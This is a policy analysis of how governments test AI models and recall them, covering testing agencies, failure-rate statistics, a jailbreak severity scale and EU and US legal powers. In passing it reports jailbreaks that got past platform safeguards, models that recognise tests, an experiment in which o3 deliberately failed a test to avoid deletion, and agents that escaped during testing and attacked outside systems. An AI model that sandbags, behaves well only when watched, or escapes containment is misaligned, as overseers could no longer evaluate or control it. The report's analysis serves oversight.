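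A testing body's authority depends on having a way to get the model and on officials who will listen to the result. AISI lacks the AI Office's legal right to obtain models, but it works closely with the NCSC, and AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister. Transformer's main complaint about CAISI is that nobody in the government or the companies has to listen to it, and it had only a peripheral part in the decisions on GPT-5.6.

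A shortage of staff is probably the main limit on the quality of tests everywhere, and most of all in Brussels. For recall decisions in Washington, the lack of authority seems to be a bigger problem than the lack of staff, because in June officials had access to experts and seem to have made little use of them. The AI Security and Innovation Act would write CAISI's existing duties into law and require a study of whether to give it further powers or move it out of its parent institute. Some legislators have discussed moving it to the Department of Energy, which already has national security expertise and supercomputers. A move might give CAISI more resources, but it wouldn't prevent a president from ignoring it.

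### Hiring and borrowing from developers

Many of the people who understand frontier models best have worked for the companies that build them. Leung was governance lead at OpenAI (Markson, 2025, *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser*), and Geoffrey Irving, another senior figure at AISI, came from DeepMind. They know how developers prepare a model for release and where a company is likely to have cut corners.

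Testers who used to work at AI companies may also share their former colleagues' assumptions, hold shares in their old company or hope to go back. A ban on hiring them would harm a small institute more than it helped. It would be better to publish their financial interests and keep them off tests of a recent employer's models. Burns's removal shows another danger, that an administration can reject an expert for having worked at a company it dislikes.

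Contractors bring similar conflicts of interest. On 5 November, five days before AISI began testing GPT-6.2 Astra, SpecterOps (2026) announced that it had joined OpenAI's partner network and would offer its customers security work using OpenAI's models. A striking result on a range it had helped build could help that business. There is no sign that the partnership affected the test, and SpecterOps had presumably done most of its work on the range by then. But few firms can build a realistic range, and many of them will want to sell services based on the models they help test, so testers should disclose such ties alongside the results.

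Borrowing staff from the company being tested is a more direct problem. To get Fable 5 back on sale, Anthropic promised to assign people to work with government testers and to supply computing power. Its engineers can explain why a tool keeps failing or how to get better performance from the model, so refusing their help would make the tests worse. But they should not choose the tasks, grade the answers or see secret tests. The company can also call its people back whenever they become inconvenient or it needs them elsewhere.

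Governments have less reason to accept free computing power. At the prices AISI reported, even CAISI could pay for dozens of similar runs. An unreleased model usually has to run on the developer's servers, but a government can pay to use them under a contract that fixes how much computing power it gets and for how long. Retraining a large model or running an open-weight one at scale costs far more, so a public supercomputer would help, such as Isambard-AI, which Britain launched at the University of Bristol in 2025.

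IFP also supports the EPIC Act, a bill to create a foundation through which companies and philanthropists could pay for fellowships and joint projects at CAISI's parent institute. This could bring in young researchers whom CAISI cannot otherwise afford. IFP would keep CAISI's core work publicly funded. This is the right limit on private money, because a developer that paid for the tests could threaten to stop paying when a recall was under discussion.

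## What tests can and cannot show about a model's risk

It is much easier to prove that a model has a fault than to prove that it has none, and more staff and money for testing will not change that. One jailbreak that others can reproduce is enough to show that the safeguards can fail, but even after a thousand failed attempts, testers can't rule out that the next one will work.

### Proving a fault and proving its absence

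The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for the US Congress, has shown how little it takes to prove a fault. In spring 2026 it covertly tested the four most used AI platforms, Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. It asked two of them for help with a bombing and the other two for help with an attack on the electrical grid. GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) reports that each platform produced a workable plan in less than 12 hours. The platforms responded with measures such as refusing requests or suspending the account, but GAO got past their safeguards with common techniques. To check that the plans would work, GAO did research, carried out surveillance and interviewed experts, which probably cost more than obtaining the plans.

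Nobody can prove that a model is safe from every attack. Vassilev (2026) proved in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* that no finite set of guardrails can stop them all. Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026) explains that some prompt will always get the model to disregard its guardrails. The proof does not show how hard that prompt is to find, and safeguards that withstand experts for six months are far better than ones that fail in an afternoon. But it means that no developer can meet a demand for perfect safeguards. Vassilev works at NIST, CAISI's parent institute, and published the proof on 14 May, a month before officials in the same government reportedly demanded perfect safeguards for Fable 5.

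### What a clean record is worth

Testers can at least estimate an upper bound on how often a safeguard fails. Suppose that every request of a certain kind has the same chance, p, of getting past the safeguards, and that a tester makes n independent attempts. The chance that none succeeds is (1 − p)ⁿ. If none does, the 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%, which is very close to 3/n when n is large.

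After 3,000 attempts without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is no more than about one in 1,000. If users make ten million such requests a day, that rate would still allow up to 10,000 failures a day. To be equally confident that there would be no more than one failure a day, the tester would need 30 million attempts without a failure.

Even this calculation is too optimistic, because real attempts are seldom independent. A thousand variations on one idea may all fail for the same reason, and would then provide little more evidence than a single attempt. Attackers also look for the weakest point and keep using it, rather than picking prompts at random.

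*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that as of January 2026 testers had made 198,000 attempts on Anthropic's defences over 1,700 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. If the attempts had been independent, this would have put a ceiling of about one in 66,000 on the success rate. In February AISI published a stronger method of attack, which uses a model's responses to improve each new attempt. In April its testers found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. This does not refute the January result, because GPT-5.5 had different defences from the ones Anthropic tested. But the January tests could not have measured resistance to a method that had not yet been published, however many attempts the testers made.

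The same arithmetic applies to an attacker who can keep trying. If a safeguard blocks a technique 99% of the time, someone who makes 300 independent attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The danger depends on what the attacker obtains and on whether the developer notices the failed attempts and closes the account before one succeeds.

### Evidence for a recall and for a return

Showing that a model should go offline can take less work than showing that it should come back. A recall can start from one failure that takes a day to find and an hour to reproduce. After a repair, testers can quickly check that the original technique no longer works, but they also need to know whether a slightly different one would. To find out, they have to invent variations and try each of them many times, and they often learn only that those variations failed.

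A government that recalled a model for one failure and demanded proof that no others existed would never let any recalled model return. Even without that demand, recalling models for a single failure would be unworkable, because all four platforms failed in GAO's tests and the rule would have removed the most popular AI products in the country. A single reproduced failure is a good reason to investigate, but not enough for a recall.

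A better question for deciding whether a recalled model can return is how much effort an attacker would need to get past its safeguards. FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests safeguards, measures this in money. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes tests of four models under identical conditions to find the cost of reliably getting help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Testers broke the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, but did not break those of Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

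A result of "held" covers only the attacks FAR.AI tried. Five days after FAR.AI published these results, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, mentioned a universal jailbreak that had got GPT-5.6 Sol to assist with cyberattacks. Gleave runs FAR.AI, so he was not writing as a critic of the leaderboard. A regulator could reasonably accept a high cost of attack as grounds for a model's return, provided that somebody keeps attacking it afterwards. NIST similarly presents Vassilev's proof as support for continuously monitoring and updating safeguards.

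### Underestimating what a model can do

Similarly, tests can show that a model has an ability more easily than they can show that it lacks one. Breaking into a network shows that a model has the ability to do so, but a model that fails may lack the ability, or the tester may not have brought it out.

Good elicitation takes a lot of work. The tester uses a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, gives it the software a human expert would use, and allows it enough time and computing power. If the transcripts show that a tool crashed or the instructions were unclear, the tester fixes the problem and runs the task again.

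A model's test result can depend heavily on the number of attempts. A model that solves a task 5% of the time will probably fail on a single try, but it has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 60 independent tries. An attacker who can tell when an answer works needs only one success. Testers should therefore report the number of tries, the time limit and the computing cost alongside the score. AISI gave a similar caution about GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on the Zero Energy range.

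Elicitation has no natural stopping point. A test meant to represent a foreign intelligence service should include a month of work by machine-learning engineers, but one meant to represent a bored teenager should not. Officials therefore have to decide which attackers worry them before they can judge whether the elicitation was good enough.

### Laboratory tasks and later versions

A test also covers only the dangers that somebody thought to test for. In 2024, Reuel and colleagues cited a review of safety evaluations that found no tests for many kinds of risk. Tests of hacking have improved a great deal since then, but they don't measure whether a chatbot will encourage a distressed user to self-harm.

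The tasks in existing tests may be easier or harder than real life. A simulated network without defenders can overstate a model's ability to attack real ones, while a short question about biology may miss the help that a model could give over weeks of conversation. A column in The American Bazaar argues that many of the most important weaknesses appear only after thousands or millions of interactions, and that a government is unlikely to find them in a 30-day review. This is probably true of faults that depend on unusual users or on other software connected to the model, but it is a less convincing argument against short tests in general, since GAO found serious faults in hours.

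Results also go out of date. GAO tested the platforms in spring and published in October, by which time Anthropic and OpenAI had released new models. Its findings are good evidence that commercial safeguards were weak in the spring, but they could not justify recalling a model released in September. Fable 5's safeguards changed during its 18 days offline, so FAR.AI's result from late July applies to the revised safeguards and cannot establish how strong the earlier ones were on 12 June.

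Some old test results can still be useful when a developer releases a new version of a model. If the developer has changed only a filter, the model's underlying abilities should be much the same, and testers can concentrate on the filter. If the developer has retrained the model, testers may need to repeat nearly every test. Without a reliable account of what changed, a careful tester has to assume that nearly every test needs repeating.

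### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell when it is being tested, is a different kind of problem because more testing does not fix it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concludes that reliable testing before release has become harder. It also says it has become "more common for models to distinguish between test settings and real-world deployment" (quoted in Briefly's *Testing can't keep up with rapidly advancing AI systems*). AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* adds that some models can change their behaviour accordingly.

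This undermines the 3/n calculation, which assumes that a model behaves in the test as it would in use. Suppose a model recognises nine tests out of ten and always behaves well when it does. Of 3,000 trials without a failure, only the 300 in which it did not recognise the test are informative, so the upper limit on its failure rate rises from one in 1,000 to one in 100. The problem is worse in practice because the tester does not know which 300 they were.

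Tests of tendency suffer most from this, and they are also becoming more important. *Evaluation Awareness*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, argues that as models gain dangerous abilities, whether they would use them matters as much as whether they could. Models can also distort tests of ability. IAPS describes a 2025 experiment in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, a testing organisation, gave the model o3 a chemistry test along with a hidden note saying that high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out the correct answers and then deliberately failed. The experiment shows that a model can choose to score low, but not how often this happens, because the note was artificial and few real tests threaten the model with deletion.

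Bad behaviour in a test is usually more informative than good behaviour, though it also needs interpreting. A model may act recklessly because nothing real appears to be at stake. Officials considering a recall over a model's tendencies should therefore also seek evidence from ordinary use, most of which is in the developer's records.

### Comparison with other models

Even if sound tests show that a model gives dangerous help, recalling it reduces the danger only if people can't easily get the same help elsewhere. GAO checked that the attack plans would work, but that doesn't show how much a chatbot adds to what a determined person could find with a search engine. To measure a model's marginal risk, an agency needs to give the same tasks to other models and, ideally, to people who have only ordinary tools.

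For a fair comparison, testers should give each model the same tools, time and number of attempts, and work equally hard to bring out its best performance. An agency that spends much more time testing the suspect model than its rivals may wrongly conclude that the suspect is uniquely dangerous. A developer defending its product may be tempted to test the rivals harder, which is one reason for an agency to repeat tests like the ones Anthropic ran on weaker models in June.

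A government needs to measure both the cost of breaking each model's safeguards and what an attacker can do with the model afterwards. FAR.AI's results help with the cost. If Gemini 3.1 Pro or Grok 4.5 could do a harmful task as well as Fable 5, recalling Fable 5 would do little to stop anyone with $300. If only Fable 5 could do the task, a recall might be worthwhile even though the other two models have weaker safeguards.

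In a later post about Fable 5, Anthropic says it tries to stop the model from finding software flaws that other widely available models cannot find. It considers it low-risk for Fable 5 to find flaws that those models can also find, though it still blocks some of this work as a precaution. Whether a result counts as a failure of Fable 5's safeguards therefore depends partly on which models Anthropic's competitors have released.

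The post uses Log4Shell, a severe flaw discovered in December 2021 in software that a vast number of programs used, to illustrate how the baseline moves. A jailbroken model that could find the flaw then, when no other tool could, would have been very dangerous. A model that can find it today adds no risk by doing so, because every scanner already detects it. A recall based on marginal risk should therefore have a review date, probably within a year, given how quickly open-weight models have been catching up on hacking.

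A marginal standard can miss gradual increases in danger. An agency could catch them by also comparing a model with the tools that were available at some fixed date. The comparison with today's tools would show what a recall could achieve, and the comparison with the earlier tools would show whether the whole market had become more dangerous and needed a different remedy.

### Four criteria for scoring a jailbreak

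The June dispute was largely about how serious one jailbreak was, and Anthropic pointed out afterwards that governments had no agreed standard for when to act. It proposed scoring jailbreaks on four criteria. Capability gain is how much more an attacker can do with the jailbreak than with existing tools, including other models. Breadth is the number of targets or harmful tasks it works on. Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill with AI models someone needs to turn the technique into an attack. Discoverability is how easily someone could get hold of the technique.

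The later draft turns these into a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Assessors add up the four scores to get a level, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. They can raise the level, for instance if no quick repair is possible, but cannot lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

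In a hypothetical example, a university team finds a way to make a hosted model search the code of shopping websites for one common type of flaw.

| Criterion | What the team finds | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The model finds somewhat more flaws than the best public alternative, but none that would surprise an expert | Low |
| Breadth | The technique works on many websites, but for only one type of flaw | Medium |
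| Ease of weaponisation | It takes a skilled user and about 25 attempts for each success | Low |
| Discoverability | The team needed months of specialist work and told only the developer | Zero |

The total would be low, and a recall would be hard to defend while the developer worked on a repair. If someone then leaked the technique, along with a program that makes the 25 attempts automatically, discoverability would jump from zero to the maximum and ease of weaponisation would rise too, although the model had not changed. If another company released an open-weight model a month later that found all the same flaws without a jailbreak, the capability gain would fall to zero, and so would the whole score, however many people knew the technique.

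That final step is logical, since a recall would no longer protect anybody. But it relies heavily on one measurement, which depends on choosing the right rival models and testing them properly. An assessor who wrongly concluded that a weaker model could do the same thing would treat a serious jailbreak as a minor one.

CNAS proposes its own criteria. Its "unlocks" and "diffusion" roughly match Anthropic's capability gain and discoverability, and its "universality" is close to breadth. CNAS also scores depth, which is whether a jailbreak works for one answer, a longer conversation or an extended task that the model carries out alone. A depth score would have been useful in June, when it was unclear whether anyone could extend Amazon's bypass. CNAS wants CAISI and the NSA to reproduce a jailbreak and its variants, try them on other companies' models, and then score it.

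### Developers writing the scale

Anthropic has a stake in how the scale works. It proposed the criteria less than three weeks after losing two products over a jailbreak that, in its own tests, offered little or no capability gain. Under its draft, Amazon's finding would probably have scored CJS-0. The rule may still be right, but a company with that stake should not be the only one to decide whether it is.

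Developers also do most of the scoring. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that companies grade the jailbreaks outsiders report to them, often by unpublished rules. In their view, companies have a reason to understate severity because they like to boast that their models withstand attack. Barton-Cooper and Gleave still support Anthropic's scale, since a published scale at least lets outsiders check the grade. They want researchers to be able to appeal to an independent expert, and companies to publish how often they overrule that expert. Gleave's organization, FAR.AI, tests models before release for many developers, sometimes for pay, so he has an interest in outside testing too, but also a reason not to offend developers.

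Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, a newsletter for security professionals, argues that a scale owned by the companies it assesses will lack credibility. The newsletter's author would prefer a body such as OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, to take charge, but admits to being biased, having helped to found OWASP's own AI scoring project. So far the industry has kept control of the work. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy*, reports that in November the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, proposed a rating system that covers capability gains, scope and ease of use.

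Even if an independent body owned the severity score for jailbreaks, the score alone could not determine whether to recall a model. Resilient Cyber draws on two decades of experience with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, has stopped using CVSS scores to decide which flaws federal agencies must fix first, because the scores don't reflect whether anybody is exploiting a flaw or whether the affected system is exposed. A jailbreak score similarly leaves out how the model is used. The same jailbreak is much worse in a model that controls a company's servers than in one that answers questions about deliveries, so restricting the dangerous use might be enough to avoid a recall.

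Anthropic's scale also covers only hacking, so it would not have helped anyone decide what to do about GPT-4o's flattery or the bomb plans GAO obtained.

### Published and missing thresholds

A test score, however accurate, is of limited use until a government decides what score justifies action. The clearest numerical threshold in law is in the EU AI Act. As Reuel and colleagues explain, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic steps of computer arithmetic). The developer must then notify the Commission, and a model classed as posing systemic risk must undergo evaluation and adversarial testing. The threshold identifies models that need examining, but it does not measure danger or account for safeguards, so exceeding it is no reason for a recall.

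Developers have published their own thresholds. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with policies for severe risks, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. The policies typically name a dangerous ability and the extra safeguards the company will add once a model has it. The companies generally decide for themselves whether a model has reached the threshold. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) says that setting and evaluating thresholds for hacking can be hard.

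European rules leave developers much of this discretion. METR (2025) wrote a sample policy, based mainly on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, in which the developer decides which risks are unacceptable. The Commission can question the developer's choice, but this does not set a public limit for every company.

The NSA's classified threshold for hacking ability determines only which models qualify for review, not which are too dangerous to sell. According to PYMNTS's *White House Tests AI Hackers, Skips Open Models*, officials told companies in August that the tests would leave out open-weight models, for which a threshold before release would be most useful.

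*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, criticizes the lack of hazard categories for AI like those for nuclear facilities. It proposes that NIST, the national laboratories and the security and health agencies publish hazard levels within six months, with required safeguards for each. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Six months is ambitious, given how much experts disagree about severity, but even rough levels would let a developer know what it had to prove.

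No government has published the figures that a recall decision would need, such as the failure rate regulators will tolerate, how much riskier than its rivals a model must be, or how much testing a repaired model must pass. Governments could publish these figures without revealing secret test questions. A regulator might announce, for example, that a named class of attack must succeed no more than once in 10,000 attempts, with 95% confidence. The developer would then know it needed about 30,000 independent attempts in which no attack succeeded, and more if any did. Officials would still have to choose which attacks to name and decide how much of the testing to repeat each time the developer changed the model.

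## What the law lets governments order, and on what evidence

Some laws describe in words, rather than figures, what officials must establish before they order a recall. The EU AI Act does this in the most detail, though its rules have a gap. American export law requires very little evidence, and British law gives ministers no power to recall an AI model.

### From suspicion to access in the EU

The European Commission has recruited 60 independent experts to a scientific panel that can alert its AI Office to a dangerous model. *Article 90*, in the European Commission's text of the AI Act, requires only that the panel have "reason to suspect" that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at the level of the whole Union. The panel must describe the facts and give its reasons. A majority of the members must agree, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025),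 so an alert needs 31 votes from a full panel. The Commission may respond by using any of its powers, but it doesn't have to.

The Commission can also request information from a developer without an alert or any suspicion of a breach. Under Article 91, it may ask for the documents that the Act already obliges the developer to keep, and anything else it needs to check compliance. It must state its legal basis and purpose, specify what it wants and set a deadline. The Commission can use this power to obtain a developer's own test records, which testing the model cannot replace.

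Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself or through outside experts, after consulting a board of member-state representatives. The office can do this to check a company's compliance only after finding that the information it gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. It can skip that step to investigate a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm from one of the most capable models. An alert from the panel can prompt such an investigation but is not required.

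The Act mentions access through a software connection (an API) and to source code. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which dates only from July, goes much further. It lets the European Commission ask for the weights, the servers that host the model and every level of access that the company's own employees have. The Commission can also make the company turn off any logging that would record what the testers did. Neither AISI nor CAISI can demand anything like this.

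The same regulation requires the Commission to consider outside experts' independence, including whether they share owners, staff or resources with a developer and whether they have had a contract with it in at least the previous 12 months. Experts must also declare their interests. SpecterOps joined OpenAI's partner network days before AISI tested an OpenAI model. If the Commission had appointed SpecterOps, it would have had to weigh that connection.

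At each of these stages, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company. The developer of a model with systemic risk can then offer commitments, such as adding a safeguard, and the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, compares this with EU competition law, under which a company can end an investigation by promising to change its behaviour, without any finding that it broke the law. Commitments could fix a fault quickly, but the developer usually knows its model far better than the Commission does, so it may offer ones that sound demanding and change little. The AI Office would need to test the model, or at least see good records, to recognise such commitments.

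### Whether a recall needs a prior evaluation

Article 93 lets the Commission request several measures "where necessary and appropriate", and the evidence it needs depends on the measure. It needs no evaluation to ask a provider to meet its obligations under Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation, copyright and appointing a representative in the EU. It can ask for measures to reduce a risk only if an Article 92 evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. It can also ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and the European Commission text does not mention an evaluation for this.

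On a literal reading, the Commission must evaluate a model before asking for a better filter, but not before asking for a recall. There are good reasons not to require an evaluation every time. An emergency may leave no time for one, and another government's tests or the company's own records may already provide strong evidence. But it is hard to see why asking for a filter should require more evidence than asking for a recall, which is the harsher measure.

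Article 93 also leaves out Article 55, which requires companies to assess and reduce the risks of models with systemic risk, among other duties. The Commission can still fine a company that neglects these duties. But to get the company to fix the problem, it has to evaluate the model, accept commitments, or use its power to have the model restricted, withdrawn or recalled.

Other parts of the law narrow the Commission's power to recall a model. A recital, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*, describes recall as one way to enforce the Act's obligations. A developer could therefore argue that the Commission must identify a breach before it recalls a model. However, a recital only guides interpretation, and Article 93 has no such condition. Article 94 of the Act gives AI developers the procedural rights in the EU's 2019 product regulation, which normally include a hearing before the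 order. EU law also requires any measure to be proportionate, so the Commission would probably need tests of both the fault and the proposed repair to recall a hosted model.

The law therefore does not require an evaluation before a recall, but the Commission would have trouble defending a recall without one unless it had good evidence from elsewhere.

The July regulation lets the Commission order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. The Commission must first make a prima facie finding that the company has broken the Act, meaning that the evidence points to a breach at first sight. There must also be an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission does not need to have evaluated the model.

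A developer might challenge the Commission's power to issue interim orders. The AI Act requires the Commission to write detailed procedures for evaluations and for proceedings that may lead to fines, but its articles on supervising general-purpose models don't mention interim orders. The developer could argue that the Commission cannot give itself such a power in a procedural regulation. The Commission could reply that it already has the power to restrict or withdraw a model, and that the regulation only sets out how to use that power quickly. Until a court decides, an interim order would carry some legal risk even with excellent evidence.

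### Fines and the EU courts

An Article 93 measure is formally a request, and the Commission cannot switch off a server in California, so it relies on the threat of a fine. Under Article 101, a developer that intentionally or negligently refuses a requested measure can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to breaking the Act's rules, withholding information, supplying misleading information and refusing access to a model.

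The official text has no lower maximum fine for withholding information or access, although Christoph mistakenly gives one of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million. A lower fine for secrecy would encourage a company with damaging records to hide them. Christoph estimates that 3% of turnover would be more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company, so 1% would be more than €3 billion. Under the single maximum, a company risks no larger fine for ignoring a recall than for withholding a document, but the Commission must consider the gravity and duration of the offence.

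Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The company can then see the evidence in the file. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can usually read unredacted documents that its own staff may not see. This would let the experts check a damaging test result without giving the company a rival's secrets or, perhaps, the test questions. These detailed rules apply to fines, while a company facing a recall has the more general rights in the product regulation.

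The EU courts would also treat a fine and a recall differently. The Court of Justice has unlimited jurisdiction over fines under the AI Act, so it can cancel, reduce or increase one. The Act gives it no similar power to replace the Commission's judgement on a recall. Judges would instead ask whether the Commission had the legal power, followed the procedure, gave adequate reasons and acted proportionately. They generally allow officials some latitude on complicated technical questions.

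The courts limit that latitude. In *Commission v Tetra Laval* (2005), a merger case, the Court of Justice held that judges must check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable, consistent and complete enough, and whether it can support the conclusion. In a recall case, judges could ask whether the Commission had tested the version on sale and whether the tests showed what the Commission claimed, but they would not rerun the tests. A recall would normally stay in force during the case unless the company persuaded the court to suspend it, and a model can go out of date before the court decides.

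### European enforcement so far

The AI Office began by sending developers formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that more than 30 companies received requests. By then the office had filled its long-vacant post of lead scientific adviser, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

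On 11 September, the Commission raised the possibility of a recall in connection with particular incidents for the first time. When a journalist asked about OpenAI agents that had interfered with outside systems, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. He was describing a power the Commission already had and did not announce a plan to use it.

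In October the AI Office sent formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' attacks on outside organisations. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, cites a Euronews report that both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily and that the office had judged them insufficient. Documents that a company volunteers do not count as information gathered under Article 91, so the office could not have used their shortcomings to justify a compliance evaluation. It can justify one if the companies' answers to the formal requests are also insufficient.

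The Commission later asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or in January, but a Commission spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

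The Act may not cover the incidents, because it exempts research and the agents escaped during tests. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but some lawyers doubt that the Act covers such failures. The exemption should not prevent the Commission from recalling a model that is already on sale. But a developer might use it to withhold records of experiments done before the launch, which could contain the best evidence about how the model behaves.

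Several campaign groups, including The Future Society, want the Commission to move faster. Their open letter, which Uuk describes, calls for the full range of measures, from evaluations to removal from the market, and for the EU to build the capacity to verify what developers report about their own models. Experience with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, suggests that fines will take a while. Christoph notes that the Commission opened proceedings against X within months of gaining its powers over large platforms, but none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year. The Commission can request a recall without waiting for such proceedings.

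### What an is-informed letter requires

In June, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick could act by is-informed letter, without a panel, an evaluation or a hearing. Such letters are confidential, and the department did not have to publish its reasons or consult other agencies. The public could read the letter to Anthropic only because Bloomberg published it four days later.

According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter cited a rule on military-intelligence users in countries including Russia, China and Venezuela. The rule lets the department require a licence when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach those users. Yet the letter covered nearly all foreign nationals, wherever they lived, and did not explain how Fable 5 or Mythos 5 would help military intelligence. Lutnick also cited a statute that allows interim controls on new technology essential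 to national security. Neither provision required the department to show that anyone had reproduced Amazon's bypass.

It is also doubtful whether using a hosted model counts as an export. Inside the United States, the rules apply when someone releases controlled technology or source code to a foreigner. A Fable 5 user sends a prompt and receives an answer, but never sees the weights or source code. The Commerce Department explained in 2016 that potential access to technology was not a release of it, as the Harvard Law Review essay points out. The department has also treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

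The government's best reply is that a competitor can distill a model by sending it a huge number of questions and training its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. But the essay compares distillation with reverse engineering ordinary software. The rules on releases to foreigners inside the United States exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work back from it to the source code. If sharing object code is not an export despite that possibility, the possibility of distillation should not turn every conversation with Fable 5 into an export.

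The essay's argument is convincing when applied to ordinary users, but less so when applied to a foreign engineer at Anthropic who handles the weights. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein has suggested another theory, under which an individual answer could be controlled technology if it contained information needed to make a controlled item. The theory might cover a model's instructions for building a weapon, but it would not easily support the June letter, which targeted the models and did not identify any such answers.

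Some export lawyers are more sympathetic to the government. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless finds the government's case persuasive because officials could stop the spread of a dangerous capability first and settle the technical merits afterwards. Loveless adds that export law has had decades to work out thresholds and evidence for chips and encryption but has barely started on AI models. Stopping a model first is reasonable in an emergency, but officials should have to produce their evidence by a fixed date.

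American courts probably would not force them to. The Export Control Reform Act, the 2018 law behind these rules, exempts most decisions made under it from the statute that normally governs judicial review of federal agencies. Companies can still argue that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. One company, Legion Legaltech, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that Fable 5 and its answers were informational materials. The controls ended a week later, which may have left the court with little to decide.

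Even a successful lawsuit might not have established whether Fable 5 was dangerous. The judge could have ruled, without looking at Amazon's findings, that a conversation with a hosted model was not an export. An EU court reviewing a recall would be much more likely to examine the tests.

### Bills in Congress

Several American bills would give the government a clearer role, but they differ in how much evidence they would produce and who would have to use it. On 25 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, the House Science Committee voted unanimously for the bill that would write CAISI into law. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, proposed raising the authorised funding to $100 million a year but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right amount, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He also withdrew an amendment to lift a cap on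 how many leading technical experts CAISI could hire. The bill would make CAISI's position more secure, but the centre would still depend on developers granting access voluntarily and could not order a recall.

Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill on 24 September that would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, according to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*. The bill would allow penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. One violation left uncorrected for a year could cost a company up to about $91 million. At that rate, a single violation would take around a century to cost Alphabet as much as the maximum fine under the EU Act, though a regulator might find many violations at once.

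In the House, the FRONTIER Act was still waiting for a committee vote in late August. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, was pressing for a September vote and wanted to add rules on containing models after the attack on Hugging Face. Such rules could apply while a company was still testing a model, before anyone outside the company could use it. The EU's research exemption causes difficulty at this same stage.

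In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft law that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Next Web reported that evaluators would not need a licence and that the draft would override some state laws. It also reported that Anthropic had promised to revise the wording on state laws after criticism from safety advocates.

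The Great American AI Act would also leave the final decision to a court, but the judge would have a licensed evaluator's findings and a standard that CAISI had set in advance. Under Anthropic's draft, the government might have to persuade the judge that the evaluator was competent and that its findings amounted to a catastrophic risk. A developer could challenge the evidence on either point.

A legal test of this kind must specify both what the government has to prove and how sure the judge must be, which are easy to confuse. American civil courts usually ask whether a claim is more likely true than not. Suppose that tests suggest a one-in-five chance that attackers could use a jailbreak to shut down hospitals. The government could not prove that such attacks would probably happen, but it might still prove that there was a catastrophic risk if the judge accepted that a one-in-five chance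 of such harm was enough. A legislature should state in the law how likely the harm must be, because otherwise the outcome will depend heavily on the judge.

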